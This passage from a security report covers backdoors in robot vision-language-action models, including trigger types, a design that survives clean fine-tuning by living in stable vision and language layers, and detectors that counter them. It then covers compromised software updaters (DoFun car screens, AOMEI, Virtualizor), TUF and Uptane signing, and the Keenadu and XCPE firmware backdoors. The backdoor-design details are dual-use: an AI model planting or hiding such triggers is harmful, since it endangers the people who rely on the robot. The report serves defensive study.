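Visible triggers seem to work less well on real robots than in simulation. Guo and colleagues compared their starting-position trigger with two older attacks that use visible triggers. In three of the four groups of simulated tasks, all three attacks succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. On the real arm, the visible triggers worked in only 36% to 76% of trials, while the starting position worked about as well as in simulation or better. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in light, viewpoint and background, but the real tasks also differed from the simulated ones.

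Li and colleagues saw a sharper drop in success between simulation and a real arm with an attack that makes the gripper open. On one model, it succeeded in over 90% of simulated runs but only 20% of trials on the arm. Their own attack succeeded about as often on the arm (50%) as in simulation (48%).

*BadVLA* reports that moving the trigger to another part of a simulated image, or heavily compressing the image, barely affected the attack. None of these experiments varied the lighting or camera angle step by step while keeping everything else the same. They show that some physical triggers work under ordinary laboratory conditions, but not how well a trigger learned in a bright workshop would work in a dim kitchen.

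### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

An owner who downloads a poisoned base model will normally fine-tune it on clean recordings, but this may not remove the backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that the attack success rate was still between 71% and 100% after further training on a different group of tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured much lower rates for the same attack, averaging 31.7% in the LIBERO simulation and 36.6% on a real arm after clean fine-tuning. They argue that the attack lasts only if the attacker can influence the owner's fine-tuning, which a publisher of base models normally can't.

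Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned clean models on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process pictures and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements, so the researchers put the backdoor only in the more stable picture and language parts. After clean fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded in 95.3% of cases in LIBERO and 79.8% on a real arm, with everyday objects such as cups and bottles as triggers. The gateway models had the same weakness, since they also kept backdoors in their most stable units.

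Huang and colleagues' backdoor also survived clean fine-tuning, although they hadn't designed it to. After 5,000 steps, success at the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 73.4%. The arm also got slightly worse at its normal tasks, so part of that drop was probably a general loss of performance. Guo and colleagues found that light fine-tuning barely affected their starting-position trigger but longer fine-tuning gradually weakened it. Fine-tuning may therefore remove a carelessly made backdoor, but an owner can't rely on it, particularly if the attacker knows which parts of the model fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

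### Defences that robot researchers have tested

Cleaning up the camera picture does little to stop these attacks. Guo and colleagues compressed the images to half quality, and their attack still succeeded in 86% of trials, while the arm became much worse at its normal tasks. This was to be expected, because their trigger isn't in the picture. Removing parts of the network that might carry the backdoor also failed. Li and colleagues tried adding an instruction that told the model to do only normal tasks. It stopped every attack, but the robot then completed no normal tasks either. Using a language model to screen instructions for suspicious words did less harm to normal tasks, but it only cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 55%.

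Monitoring the robot model while it runs looks more promising. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns from normal runs how the numbers inside the model usually look and how they change from one layer of the network to the next. It raises an alarm if either departs too far from normal, so nobody has to know the trigger in advance. The detector learned from three simulated tasks and was tested on seven others. It caught 100% of triggered runs under *BadVLA*, 83.4% under an attack that redirects the robot to another goal and 73.6% under one that opens the gripper. In the test of the redirection attack, it also raised a false alarm in 8.6% of normal runs, which would soon annoy an owner if each alarm stopped the robot. On a real arm, the detector caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

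*TrustVLA* (2026) looks for a small area of the picture that has an unusually strong influence on the model. If covering that area returns the model's internal uncertainty to normal, the area probably contains a trigger, and the robot can continue with it covered. This method made both *BadVLA* and Zhou and colleagues' longer-lasting attack less successful without retraining the model. But covering part of the picture can't remove a trigger that is a starting position or a code word, and the tests of *TMT* didn't include a trigger based on the robot's position either.

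Once someone has found the trigger, the owner can remove the backdoor by retraining the model. The method in *TMT* keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model, records its movements in scenes without the trigger, and trains a second copy to make the same movements with or without the trigger. This raised success at the normal task to between 92.2% and 95.5% with the trigger present, and changed performance without it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

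Finding the trigger is the difficult part, and combined triggers make it harder. Syeda and Elmahallawy tried each trigger from their three-part version alone and in every pair, and none set off the backdoor. An investigator who suspected the starting position and tested it with ordinary instructions would therefore not see the attacker's movement. But the arm might still behave oddly. When Syeda and Elmahallawy ran this test on their two-part version, only 24% of the predicted movements were close to normal.

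## Car screens infected through their updater, and the Uptane design for safer updates

To plant a backdoor in a robot's model, an attacker needs poisoned recordings or control of the training. An attacker who controls a device's updater needs neither, because the updater will install an ordinary malicious program. This happened to several models of Android car screen that run firmware from the company DoFun.

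Engineers call such a screen a head unit. It handles navigation and music, sometimes controls a few other car functions, and often has its own SIM card. Some cars come with one, and owners of older cars can add one. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky found an unfamiliar Android app with no user interface. Malware often poses as a game or a useful tool so that people will install it. Because this app had no such disguise, Kaspersky suspected that it was reaching devices without their owners' knowledge.

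### How the updater installed the malware

Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* traces the app to TWCore, a legitimate program in DoFun's firmware that collects usage data and installs updates. A server under the domain cardoor.cn sends TWCore messages listing apps to download and install. TWCore first checks whether the screen already has each app, unless the message sets installNotExists to true, in which case it skips the check and installs apps even if the screen has never had them.

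The setting matters because of how Android uses signatures. Every Android app carries its developer's signature, and Android won't replace an installed app with a version signed with a different key. An attacker without the navigation company's key therefore can't swap the navigation app for a false one. But when an app is new to the device, Android has no earlier signature to compare, so it accepts any developer's key, including one the attacker created. Kaspersky's account of TWCore mentions no further check on who made a new app.

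The infection ran in stages. TWCore installed a small app called JarService, which decrypted a second program hidden inside it. That program contacted the attackers' server and downloaded a third, which reported the screen's model, the name of its Wi-Fi network and other details, and then checked for new commands every 90 minutes. Splitting malware this way keeps the first file small and fairly uninformative, and lets the attackers change the later stages without using the updater again. Kaspersky obtained seven versions of the third stage by guessing version numbers in the download addresses.

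The third stage accepted nine commands that let the attackers show advertisements, open web pages, fake clicks on advertisements and run any additional code. None was meant for controlling the car itself. Kaspersky saw the attackers use only two of the commands, one to make web requests and one to download a module called "zhima", which turns the screen into a proxy. The operators of a proxy network sell access to other people's internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household or, in this case, a car. Kaspersky names both ad fraud and the proxy network as purposes, but the evidence for the proxy network is stronger.

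### Who was behind it, and how they may have got in

Kaspersky attributes the malware with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which has links to the BADBOX network of infected Android devices. Part of the evidence is the name "mosdk" in the code, which led to a malicious app on TV boxes with a component called AdmoyuService. The overlap between the servers is better evidence, because names are easy to copy. Researchers at Nokia Deepfield independently found the same proxy module on TV boxes and connected its servers to the same group.

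How the attackers gained use of DoFun's channel is unknown. According to a Kaspersky press release (2026), TWCore received instructions from the manufacturer's own server. The three published download addresses for JarService are also under cardoor.cn and contain dates in November 2024, June 2025 and June 2026. If these are upload dates, somebody was able to put malware there over a period of 19 months.

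An intruder might have broken into the server, or an employee might have misused it. DoFun might also have accepted an app from a business partner without knowing what it did. Or an attacker might have used a stolen password. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to send a malicious script through the update channel of cPGuard, a security program for web servers. Kaspersky published nothing that shows which of these explanations is correct for DoFun.

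DoFun told Kaspersky that it had fixed the problem. Kaspersky doesn't describe the fix, estimate how many screens were infected or say whether the fix removes malware from them.

### Two attacks on ordinary software in 2026

AOMEI makes a backup program for Windows. Between April and July 2026, intruders repeatedly altered configuration files on its servers and restored the originals five to ten minutes later, according to Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Any copy of the program that fetched the altered files could receive malware.

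Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, found that the program checked the downloaded archive against a hash, but that this hash was in the same configuration file as the download address. Nothing authenticated that file, so the intruders could replace both the hash and the address, and the download would still pass the check. They also used a channel that AOMEI had built for promotional pop-ups, which probably received less scrutiny than the program's main updates.

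The short windows made the attack hard to find afterwards. Someone who downloaded the configuration file once a day at a random time would have had a 0.7% chance of doing so during a particular ten-minute window. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that AOMEI first blamed interception between its servers and its customers, and found traces of the intrusion only after the researchers supplied an exact time.

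In late August 2026, an attacker intercepted traffic to the update server of Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers. Networks on the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and routers prefer the announcement for the smallest matching block. The attacker announced a block of 256 addresses that included the update server. The genuine announcement, from the hosting company Hetzner, covered 65,536 addresses, so routers preferred the false one. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) reports that the episode lasted about 33 hours, with a lull of roughly 11 hours in the middle. While the false route was active, about 72% of the 368 networks that feed a public routing monitor used it.

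Two safeguards failed to stop this. Many networks check whether the last network named in an announcement has permission to use the address block. The attacker named Hetzner as that network, and Hetzner's permission record allowed blocks as small as 256 addresses, as Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* explains. The attacker also obtained a valid certificate for Virtualizor's domains. Computers use certificates to confirm which website they have reached. The company that issued this one tested control of the domains by contacting their servers, and the false route sent that test to the attacker too.

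Virtualizor confirmed that a handful of servers received a malicious update. It can't list them all, because their requests never reached its logs. An encrypted connection with a valid certificate didn't protect those servers, since it only showed that they had reached whoever controlled the domain's traffic at the time. A signature on the update file itself can be checked whatever route the file took.

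### How The Update Framework divides the signing

However, relying on one signing key creates a single point of failure. The Update Framework (TUF) is built on the assumption that an attacker will eventually break into a server or steal a key, and is meant to limit what they can do next. Researchers began work on it in 2009, and its users include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. TUF publishes four kinds of small signed files alongside the software, each kind with its own role and keys.

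| Role | What its file contains | Where the secret key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each approved software file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every current targets file | Offline or online |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | Online |

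An offline key is stored on equipment without a network connection, such as a small signing device in a safe. An intruder on the internet can't reach it, but a person has to fetch it for every signature. An online key is stored on a server that signs automatically, which suits a timestamp file that may need a new signature every day.

The device leaves the factory with a trusted root file. When it looks for updates, it first gets any newer root file, then the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot file gives the version of the targets file, and the targets file gives the hash of the new software. At each step the device checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. It installs the software only if the whole chain is consistent.

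Suppose the device last accepted version 40 of the timestamp file, and an attacker offers version 31 with the old software that went with it. This is a rollback attack, which uses the maker's genuine signatures to bring back a security hole that had been fixed. The device rejects the old file because 31 is lower than 40.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying version 40 after the maker has published version 41 with an urgent patch. The version number hasn't fallen, so the device can detect the attack only from the expiry date. If timestamp files are valid for one day, the device will notice within a day that its information is out of date. It still can't install the patch while the attacker blocks the connection, but it can raise an alarm.

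A thief needs different keys for different attacks. A thief with the timestamp key can keep renewing the date on an old snapshot, which prolongs a freeze until the snapshot or another file expires. Having the snapshot key too also allows a mixed-version attack, which combines genuine files that don't belong together. Installing false software requires the targets key as well. Anyone with enough root keys can do all of this, because the root file specifies the keys for every other role.

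### Why two of three keys are safer than one

TUF can require several signatures for the same file. Suppose three employees each have one root key and any two must sign. If each key has an independent 5% chance of theft over some period, the thief succeeds by getting exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

The rule therefore has a 0.725% chance of failing, compared with 5% for a single key. The maker can also lose one key and still sign. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the chance of a successful theft to 0.0125%, but one broken signing device would stop every change to the root file. Accepting any one of the three would be worse than having a single key, because a thief would have a 14.3% chance of getting at least one.

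The calculation assumes that the keys are independent. If two of the employees keep their keys on the same server, and an intruder has a 5% chance of breaking into it, the intruder gets both keys and the failure rate returns to 5%, almost seven times what the formula gives. Shared staff have a similar effect. If there is a 2% chance that an administrator with access to all three machines turns dishonest or is tricked, and the keys are otherwise independent, the failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%. Most of that comes from the shared administrator.

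A single flaw may affect every key kept on the same model of signing device, and a single burglary may expose the keys of every employee in the same office. A maker would do better to spread its keys across different people, places and equipment than to add a fourth key stored with the others. Separation doesn't help against malicious code that an intruder inserts before signing.

### Two repositories for one car

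Cars are harder to update safely than phones. A car can have more than 100 small computers, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025). The computers that control the brakes and the windows come from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may contain different parts. Many of the computers have little memory and no internet connection.

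Uptane adapts TUF to these conditions by using two servers, called repositories. The image repository stores the approved software for every part as complete files, called images, and the keys used to sign its lists should be kept offline. The director repository keeps an inventory of each car and selects the images that car should install. It has to sign new instructions whenever a car requests them, so its keys are online and more exposed.

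*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Each computer in the car signs a report of its current software. The primary, a more powerful computer with an outside connection, collects these reports and sends them to the director, which replies with signed instructions. The primary then fetches the image repository's lists, checks them and confirms that both repositories give the same hash for every image. It downloads the images, checks their hashes and passes them on to the other computers, the secondaries, which make their own checks.

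A computer that does full verification checks the files from both repositories and compares them. One that does partial verification may check only the director's targets file and the image. Version 1.1.0 of the Uptane standard requires full verification from every primary and at least partial verification from every secondary that accepts over-the-air updates. A computer that can't do even partial verification must not receive these updates. Carmakers choose the type of verification for each computer, and Uptane's deployment guide, *best practices*, lists this as one of the three big decisions about each one.

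Partial verification depends on the primary to make the comparison. An attacker in the right position on the car's internal network can bypass this comparison by sending instructions directly to a secondary. The common network types in cars have no built-in security, and thieves have stolen cars by injecting false messages into these networks.

### Which stolen keys permit which attack

Lorch and colleagues studied attacks on computers with partial verification, assuming the attacker could read, block, replay and insert messages. They found that three of the four main attacks needed fewer keys than an earlier analysis, written partly by Uptane's designers, had concluded.

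| Attack | Result | Stolen keys needed | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False software | The computer installs the attacker's program | Director | Director, plus the image repository's targets, snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Rollback | It installs a genuine old version | Director | The same |
| Freeze | It misses new versions | None | Director, plus the image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys |
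| Mixed versions | It receives instructions for genuine images that don't work together | Director | Director |

In these results, the attacker with the director's keys can also insert messages inside the car. To install a malicious program, the attacker signs an instruction containing its hash and sends the instruction and the program to the secondary. The secondary checks only the director's signature, which is valid. A computer with full verification would also look for the hash in the image repository's list and not find it, so the attacker would need that repository's keys too.

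Full verification should also stop the rollback, provided that the image repository's list includes version numbers. It is less useful against mixed versions, because every image is genuine and listed. If the new brake software needs a message that the old engine software never sends, the two could fail together even though both passed every check. An attacker inside the car can leave incompatible versions installed without a stolen key, presumably by letting one computer's update through and blocking another's.

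The freeze attack needs no keys because many car computers don't have an accurate clock and get the time in signed messages from a time server. An attacker who blocks these messages can leave the clock at last month's date and replay old instructions, which then never seem to expire. Lorch and colleagues found that the standard didn't clearly require a computer to stop updating when the time was missing. One passage in the deployment guide said the primary should continue, and another said all computers should stop.

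An attacker can carry out a rollback without stealing any key if two optional features are missing: the repositories don't raise the version number whenever a file changes, and the files leave out the version numbers of the images. A carmaker might leave out the image version numbers on purpose, so that a computer can switch freely between two versions the carmaker considers equivalent. The paper's text says that the attacker otherwise needs only access to the connection outside the car, but its summary of attacks also requires access to the car's internal network.

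In another attack, the attacker replays an old inventory to the director, which then chooses updates for software the car no longer has. Lorch and colleagues reported their findings to Uptane's standards body. By the time they published, version 2.1 had addressed the replayed inventories, but the freeze attack was still an open issue.

### What formal analysis can and can't settle

Lorch and colleagues found these attacks with formal analysis, in which software searches a mathematical description of a system for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. They tested eight rules, such as "a computer never installs an older version", in nine scenarios, from no attacker to one who had compromised a supplier, which gave 72 combinations to check. The analysis found eleven attacks, six of them new.

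A formal proof covers much more than a set of tests, but only for the system as described. Lorch and colleagues modelled a car with one primary and two secondaries, assumed that nobody could break the cryptography, and left out a feature that lets one party pass signing rights to another. They report in the introduction that the software settled 69 of the 72 questions, which would leave three unfinished, but later report that it ran out of time on six.

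Boureanu's (2024) analysis of Uptane version 2.0, *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard*, also found flaws. According to Lorch and colleagues, some of its proofs took more than 20 hours on servers with 400 gigabytes of memory, or never finished.

In *A Formal Framework for Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Update Systems*, Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues developed a formal method for generating attacks on Uptane and ran those attacks against a working implementation. According to Hagen and colleagues' summary of the results, Uptane withstood the modelled attacks when all its defences were present, but a freeze attack became possible when the software left out the expiry check. A carmaker could easily make that mistake, because a car without the check would still update normally when it wasn't under attack.

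Hagen and colleagues analysed a different design, UniSUF, which prepares a unique update file for each vehicle. They used the program ProVerif to prove, among other things, that the software comes from an authentic source and that an attacker can't replay an old update. In their abstract, they list the guarantee that every update eventually ends among the properties they formally verified, but in the body of the paper they say they argued for this without a mechanical proof. The comparison with Uptane is also uneven, because the Uptane studies gave attackers stolen keys and looked for damage, while Hagen and colleagues mainly set out to show that the new design meets its own requirements.

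### How many cars use it

Uptane is widely described as the industry standard, but it is hard to tell how many cars apply all of it. Lorch and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers were adding it to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Honda, Ford, Mercedes and others use. That version left out core parts of the standard, including some of the checks on signed files, and Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete implementation that was freely available. Commercial update services that support Uptane had customers such as Renault and Bosch. A carmaker's use of Automotive Grade Linux or one of these services therefore doesn't show which checks its cars make.

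Older cars are particularly difficult because a carmaker can't easily add memory to a window controller. Version 2.0.0 of the standard, released in March 2022, was partly meant to suit such systems better, according to DeLong (2022), in *Uptane V.2.0.0*. Cars with many computers have a different problem. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) points out that a car with 100 computers sends 100 signed reports, and the director has to check every signature each time the car asks for updates. The paper proposes combining the reports into one proof. Making the old method look slow helps the paper's case, but the arithmetic is right, and the work grows with every computer a carmaker adds.

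### A simpler signed file for small devices

A thermostat or soil sensor may have only about 10 kilobytes of working memory, and its maker may not want to run two repositories. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, started a group called SUIT (Software Updates for the Internet of Things) for such devices. RFC 9019 (2021) describes the general architecture, and RFC 9124 (2022) lists the information an update should carry and the attacks each item guards against.

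SUIT is built around a manifest, a small signed file that accompanies the firmware. The manifest contains the firmware's hash and size, the type of device it is meant for, where in memory to put it, and a sequence number that must rise with each release. The device checks the manifest before it installs anything, so nobody has to trust the website, phone or USB stick that delivered the update. This check would stop an attack like the one on Virtualizor as long as the attacker had no signing key.

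The sequence number stops a rollback, and the device type prevents a lamp from installing firmware for a lock. Freeze attacks are harder to stop. RFC 9124 allows an expiry date but makes it optional, and a device without a reliable clock couldn't use one. Someone who steals a key that the device accepts for firmware can sign false software, unless the maker requires further signatures. SUIT gives a small device much of the protection of TUF's targets file, but less protection if a key is stolen.

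### Which versions of the DoFun attack Uptane would have stopped

If DoFun had run its own Uptane repositories and delivered every app through them, a head unit with its own internet connection would normally have acted as a primary and done full verification. How much this would have helped depends on what the attackers controlled, which nobody has established.

If the attackers had only diverted traffic or altered files on the download server, Uptane would have stopped the attack. JarService wouldn't have matched any signed hash, and the attackers could at most have delayed genuine updates. Uptane would also have stopped an intruder who got into TWCore's message server but found no keys there. The intruder could still have sent a message requesting a new app, with installNotExists set to true, but the screen would have had no approval to install it.

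An intruder who also stole the director's online keys could have ordered a screen to install an unsuitable combination of genuine apps. The image repository's list would still not have included JarService. To add it, the intruder would have needed the offline keys, or access to an employee or build server that could get it signed. If DoFun had kept both repositories' keys on one server for convenience, a single break-in would have been enough, as it was for the two root keys on a shared machine.

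Uptane wouldn't have helped if DoFun itself had approved JarService, whether through a dishonest employee or a deal with an advertising partner. The later stages came from the attackers' servers without passing through the updater, so Uptane wouldn't have checked them either. A reviewer might have questioned why an app with no interface contained encrypted code, but Uptane doesn't require such a review.

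If DoFun had used Uptane only for firmware and left TWCore's app messages unchanged, the attack would have worked in the same way. The intruders at AOMEI similarly used the channel for promotional pop-ups. If DoFun's keys had been stolen, the company could have replaced them through the root file once it discovered the theft. But it would still have had to remove JarService from every infected screen, because JarService was an ordinary user app, and Android normally keeps such apps when it installs new firmware.

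## Tablets and TV boxes that left the factory with backdoors

DoFun's car screens received their malware through an updater, but some tablets and TV boxes are sold with malicious code already in their firmware. Their owners have no clean earlier version to restore, and the maker's signature covers the malicious code too. Two such cases became public in 2026. The tablet brands in the Keenadu case may have been victims of one of their suppliers, while Google concluded that the maker of the TV boxes in the XCPE case built the backdoor itself.

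### BADBOX 2.0

This had happened before with cheap Android devices. BADBOX, a botnet (a group of infected devices that someone controls remotely), came to light in 2023. In March 2025, Google and several security companies partly disrupted its successor, BADBOX 2.0, which had infected more than a million devices, according to CE Pro's *Android TV Devices Again Subject of Large Botnet Operation* (2025). The infected devices included TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car screens, most of them from Chinese factories.

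The backdoor reached these devices in three ways, according to a summary of the research by Claremont Graduate University (2025). Some devices had it in their firmware from the start. Others downloaded it from the attackers' server when the owner first switched them on. In the remaining cases, owners installed an infected app from an unofficial app store. Devices that download the backdoor later leave less for a factory inspector to find, perhaps only a small program that connects to the server.

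BADBOX 2.0 targeted devices running the free, open-source version of Android, which a maker can use without passing Google's tests. But the boxes in the XCPE case had passed those tests and been certified, so certification doesn't guarantee that a device is safe.

### How Keenadu got into every app

Kaspersky disclosed the Keenadu backdoor in February 2026. According to CyberInsider's *New Keenadu Android backdoor found pre installed in tablet firmware*, Kaspersky came across it while searching for firmware infections similar to Triada, a backdoor it had earlier found in counterfeit Android devices.

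On the infected tablets, libandroid_runtime.so, a core component that every Android app needs to run, contained code from a malicious static library. A static library is a file of machine code that build tools copy into a larger program. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* reports that the library was added while the firmware was being built, before the tablets reached customers.

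When an Android device starts, it launches a process called Zygote, which loads the code that all apps share. Each time the owner opens an app, Zygote copies itself, and the copy becomes the app. Keenadu injected itself into Zygote, so every app on the tablet had a copy of the backdoor in its memory, as Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware* explains.

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game can't read a banking app's data. Keenadu was already inside both apps, so this separation didn't stop it. It could download further modules that targeted the data of particular apps. In some firmware versions, Kaspersky also found Keenadu in system programs, including the facial recognition service and the launcher, which displays the home screen.

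### The evidence for a compromised supplier

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firmware of one infected tablet, the Alldocube iPlay 50 mini Pro, contained Keenadu as early as 18 August 2023, two and a half years before Kaspersky published its findings. Every infected firmware file had a valid signature, and some tablets received the infected version as an over-the-air update. If their earlier firmware was clean, owners who installed updates promptly got the backdoor sooner than those who delayed.

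The signatures make it unlikely that a shop or distributor was responsible. A dishonest distributor can open the packaging and install altered firmware, but can't sign it with the maker's key. Whoever added the library must have done so before the firmware was signed or had access to the keys. It was more likely added before signing, because it became part of a core component during the build, and someone with stolen keys would still have needed a way to get the files into factories and onto update servers.

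The same backdoor was also in tablets from several brands. A shared supplier, such as a contract manufacturer or a firm that sells ready-made components, would explain this more simply than separate break-ins at each company. Kaspersky didn't name the other brands, so outsiders can't easily check whether they shared a supplier.

This is fairly good evidence that the problem arose inside the supply chain, but it doesn't show who was dishonest. An intruder may have slipped the library into a supplier's code, an employee may have taken a bribe to add it, or the supplier may have agreed to it. Kaspersky found links between Keenadu and three other Android botnets, Triada, BADBOX and Vo1d. Those links may help identify who ran the backdoor, but someone else may have put it into the tablets.

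### What Google found on Videostrong's boxes

Videostrong Technology, a company in Shenzhen, makes TV boxes under its own name and for other brands. In late October 2026, Google and its partners cut off the servers of a botnet of more than 1.3 million such boxes. The botnet is called XCPE after x.cpe, the main program of the backdoor on the boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that Videostrong deliberately developed the backdoor and ran it for money.

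This program ran with system privileges, which gave it far more power than an app the owner installs. It fetched its settings from a server and then kept a connection open to receive instructions, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). These instructions could make the box install apps silently, run commands, capture the screen or enter keystrokes.

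Google found that Videostrong sold this access to criminal affiliates and loaded their programs onto the boxes. Most of these programs turned a box into a proxy, as had happened to the car screens, and one box could contain up to three competing proxy programs. Others faked ad views or installed more malware. One family of installers was called Moyu, like the group that Kaspersky blames for the infected car screens, though a shared name alone is weak evidence of a shared operator. Google also saw the operators take live screenshots and copy account details.

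The argument that the backdoor was deliberate rests partly on how widespread it was. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that it was in many models and brands over several years, and that Google doesn't believe a rogue employee or a mistake was to blame. Google has a reason to stress the maker's guilt, since its own tests had let the boxes through, but it has admitted that the tests had a gap.

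*Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, also found malware from Videostrong on MECOOL boxes. Krebs describes MECOOL as a brand of another Chinese company, Skyworth Technology. The finding supports Google's, though Synthient also took part in the takedown. Neither Krebs nor IntelFusions includes a reply from Videostrong, so the public account of the company's motives comes from Google and its partners.

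### How the boxes passed their tests

Google requires makers of certified Android devices to pass compatibility and security tests. Videostrong got around them with code that loaded only after the device's first boot and with obfuscation, which means scrambling code so that a reader can't easily tell what it does. Obfuscation makes malicious code harder to find by reading it, and the delay hides it from testers who watch the device run but stop before the code loads. The doorbell model's backdoor escaped testing in a similar way, because the test pictures didn't include the umbrella.

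Google has since changed its review process to close this gap. A tester can, for example, restart each box several times and leave it running for a month. But a maker who knows about the test before designing the code can have it wait for two months, or for a command that the maker's server never sends to the laboratory's internet address. The tester has to guess what the code is waiting for.

Testers can reduce that advantage by buying boxes from ordinary shops, so the maker doesn't know which ones they will examine. Synthient bought boxes this way with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, and took the boxes apart.

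A maker could make the malware harder to detect by activating it on only some boxes. If it chose 5% of them at random, an inspector who ran 20 boxes would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one active box in the sample. With 60 boxes, the chance rises to 95%. The maker would also give up most of its income from the malware, since the other 95% of boxes would earn nothing from it. Ordinary buyers can't carry out such tests and have to rely on other people's judgement. According to Synthient, MECOOL boxes became very popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed them in 2023.

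### Why owners couldn't remove XCPE

An Android device stores the owner's apps and data in one partition of its storage and the maker's software in others, which the owner normally can't change. If an owner uninstalled XCPE, the box reinstalled it at the next restart from a copy in the maker's /oem/ partition.

The backdoor also disabled Google Play Protect, Android's built-in check for harmful apps, by changing the setting that controls it. It erased the records of what the user had agreed to, according to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026).

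In August 2026, the operators began sending new programs with names that imitate parts of Android, such as com.android.system.ntp. Several used an exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, to copy themselves into the system partition. An owner who managed to erase the copy in the /oem/ partition could therefore still have malware elsewhere in the firmware.

In *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, Arntz (2026) advises owners to disconnect a suspect box and ask the seller or manufacturer for clean firmware or a replacement. Owners of a box sold under Videostrong's own name would have to trust new firmware from the company that Google blames for the compromised firmware, so a replacement from another maker is probably safer.

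### How many devices were infected?

Google says "more than 1.3 million" TV boxes have this backdoor. TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, counted 1,472,554 infected devices in 206 models between 3 June and 1 October 2026, and considers that a minimum. Its count is about 13% above 1.3 million, which is consistent with Google's statement.

The figures may differ for several reasons. A four-month count picks up boxes that owners switch on only occasionally, which a shorter one would miss. TrendAI counted devices, while Google's figure is for TV boxes, and XCPE also turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth equipment. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, calls Google's number "highly conservative".

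Videostrong's affiliates also spread their malware in other ways, and Google's takedown shut down the servers that controlled it. Google expects the affiliates to lose at least 10 million additional devices, which don't belong in a count of infected Videostrong boxes.

Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most infections in TrendAI's count. The United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada had between about 26,000 and 42,000 each, together at most a seventh of the total. Owners will have trouble telling whether their box is infected. Synthient has published 182 model names, but warns that a matching name doesn't prove an infection.

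### Why the maker's signature can't expose the maker

A valid signature shows only that the maker approved a file, so infected firmware passes the check if the maker signs it. Uptane's separate signing roles would make it harder for someone who stole a key to send out false firmware, but they wouldn't have helped here because Videostrong would have held the keys for every role.

Exposing a malicious maker therefore requires someone outside the company with more evidence than the company's approval. That person could examine how the maker built the firmware, compare the finished file with its source code, or watch what the device does. Each method would have worked differently on Keenadu and XCPE.

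### Recording how the firmware was built

Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was built. It normally contains the file's hash, the version of the source code, the build instructions and the identity of the service that ran them. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains.

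SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 only requires that the record exists. At level 2, a dedicated build service creates and signs it, so an engineer can't simply make one up on a laptop. At level 3, the service must also keep builds separate from each other and keep its signing key out of reach of the instructions a customer's build runs.

Whether this would have stopped Keenadu depends on how the library got into the build. A level 3 service starts each build in a fresh environment and takes the code from a recorded version, which should make it very difficult for an intruder to add the library on the build server without changing the approved source code.

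If a supplier had delivered the library as one of its normal components, however, the build service would have included it as instructed and produced an accurate record, with nothing to mark the library as malicious. The record could still have been useful in February 2026, because if every brand had published a list of components with their hashes, anyone could have searched those lists for the library and found the affected models within hours. But SLSA doesn't require a complete list of components, even at level 3.

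Provenance offers less protection against XCPE because Videostrong could have put the backdoor into its own source code and had a trustworthy build service compile it. The provenance record would then have shown that the firmware came from Videostrong's code, which nobody disputes.

### Rebuilding the firmware independently

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Most builds aren't reproducible by default. The tools may insert the current time, for instance, or combine files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers have to remove such differences one by one. Volunteers have done this for most of the software packages in Debian, a free operating system.

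If a tablet's firmware build is reproducible, an independent laboratory could check it by building the firmware from source and comparing its hash with that of the maker's file, leaving out the signature. Matching hashes would show that the maker's build server added nothing, while a mismatch would need investigation. This check would have exposed Keenadu if the malicious library had been on the build server but not in the source code that the laboratory received.

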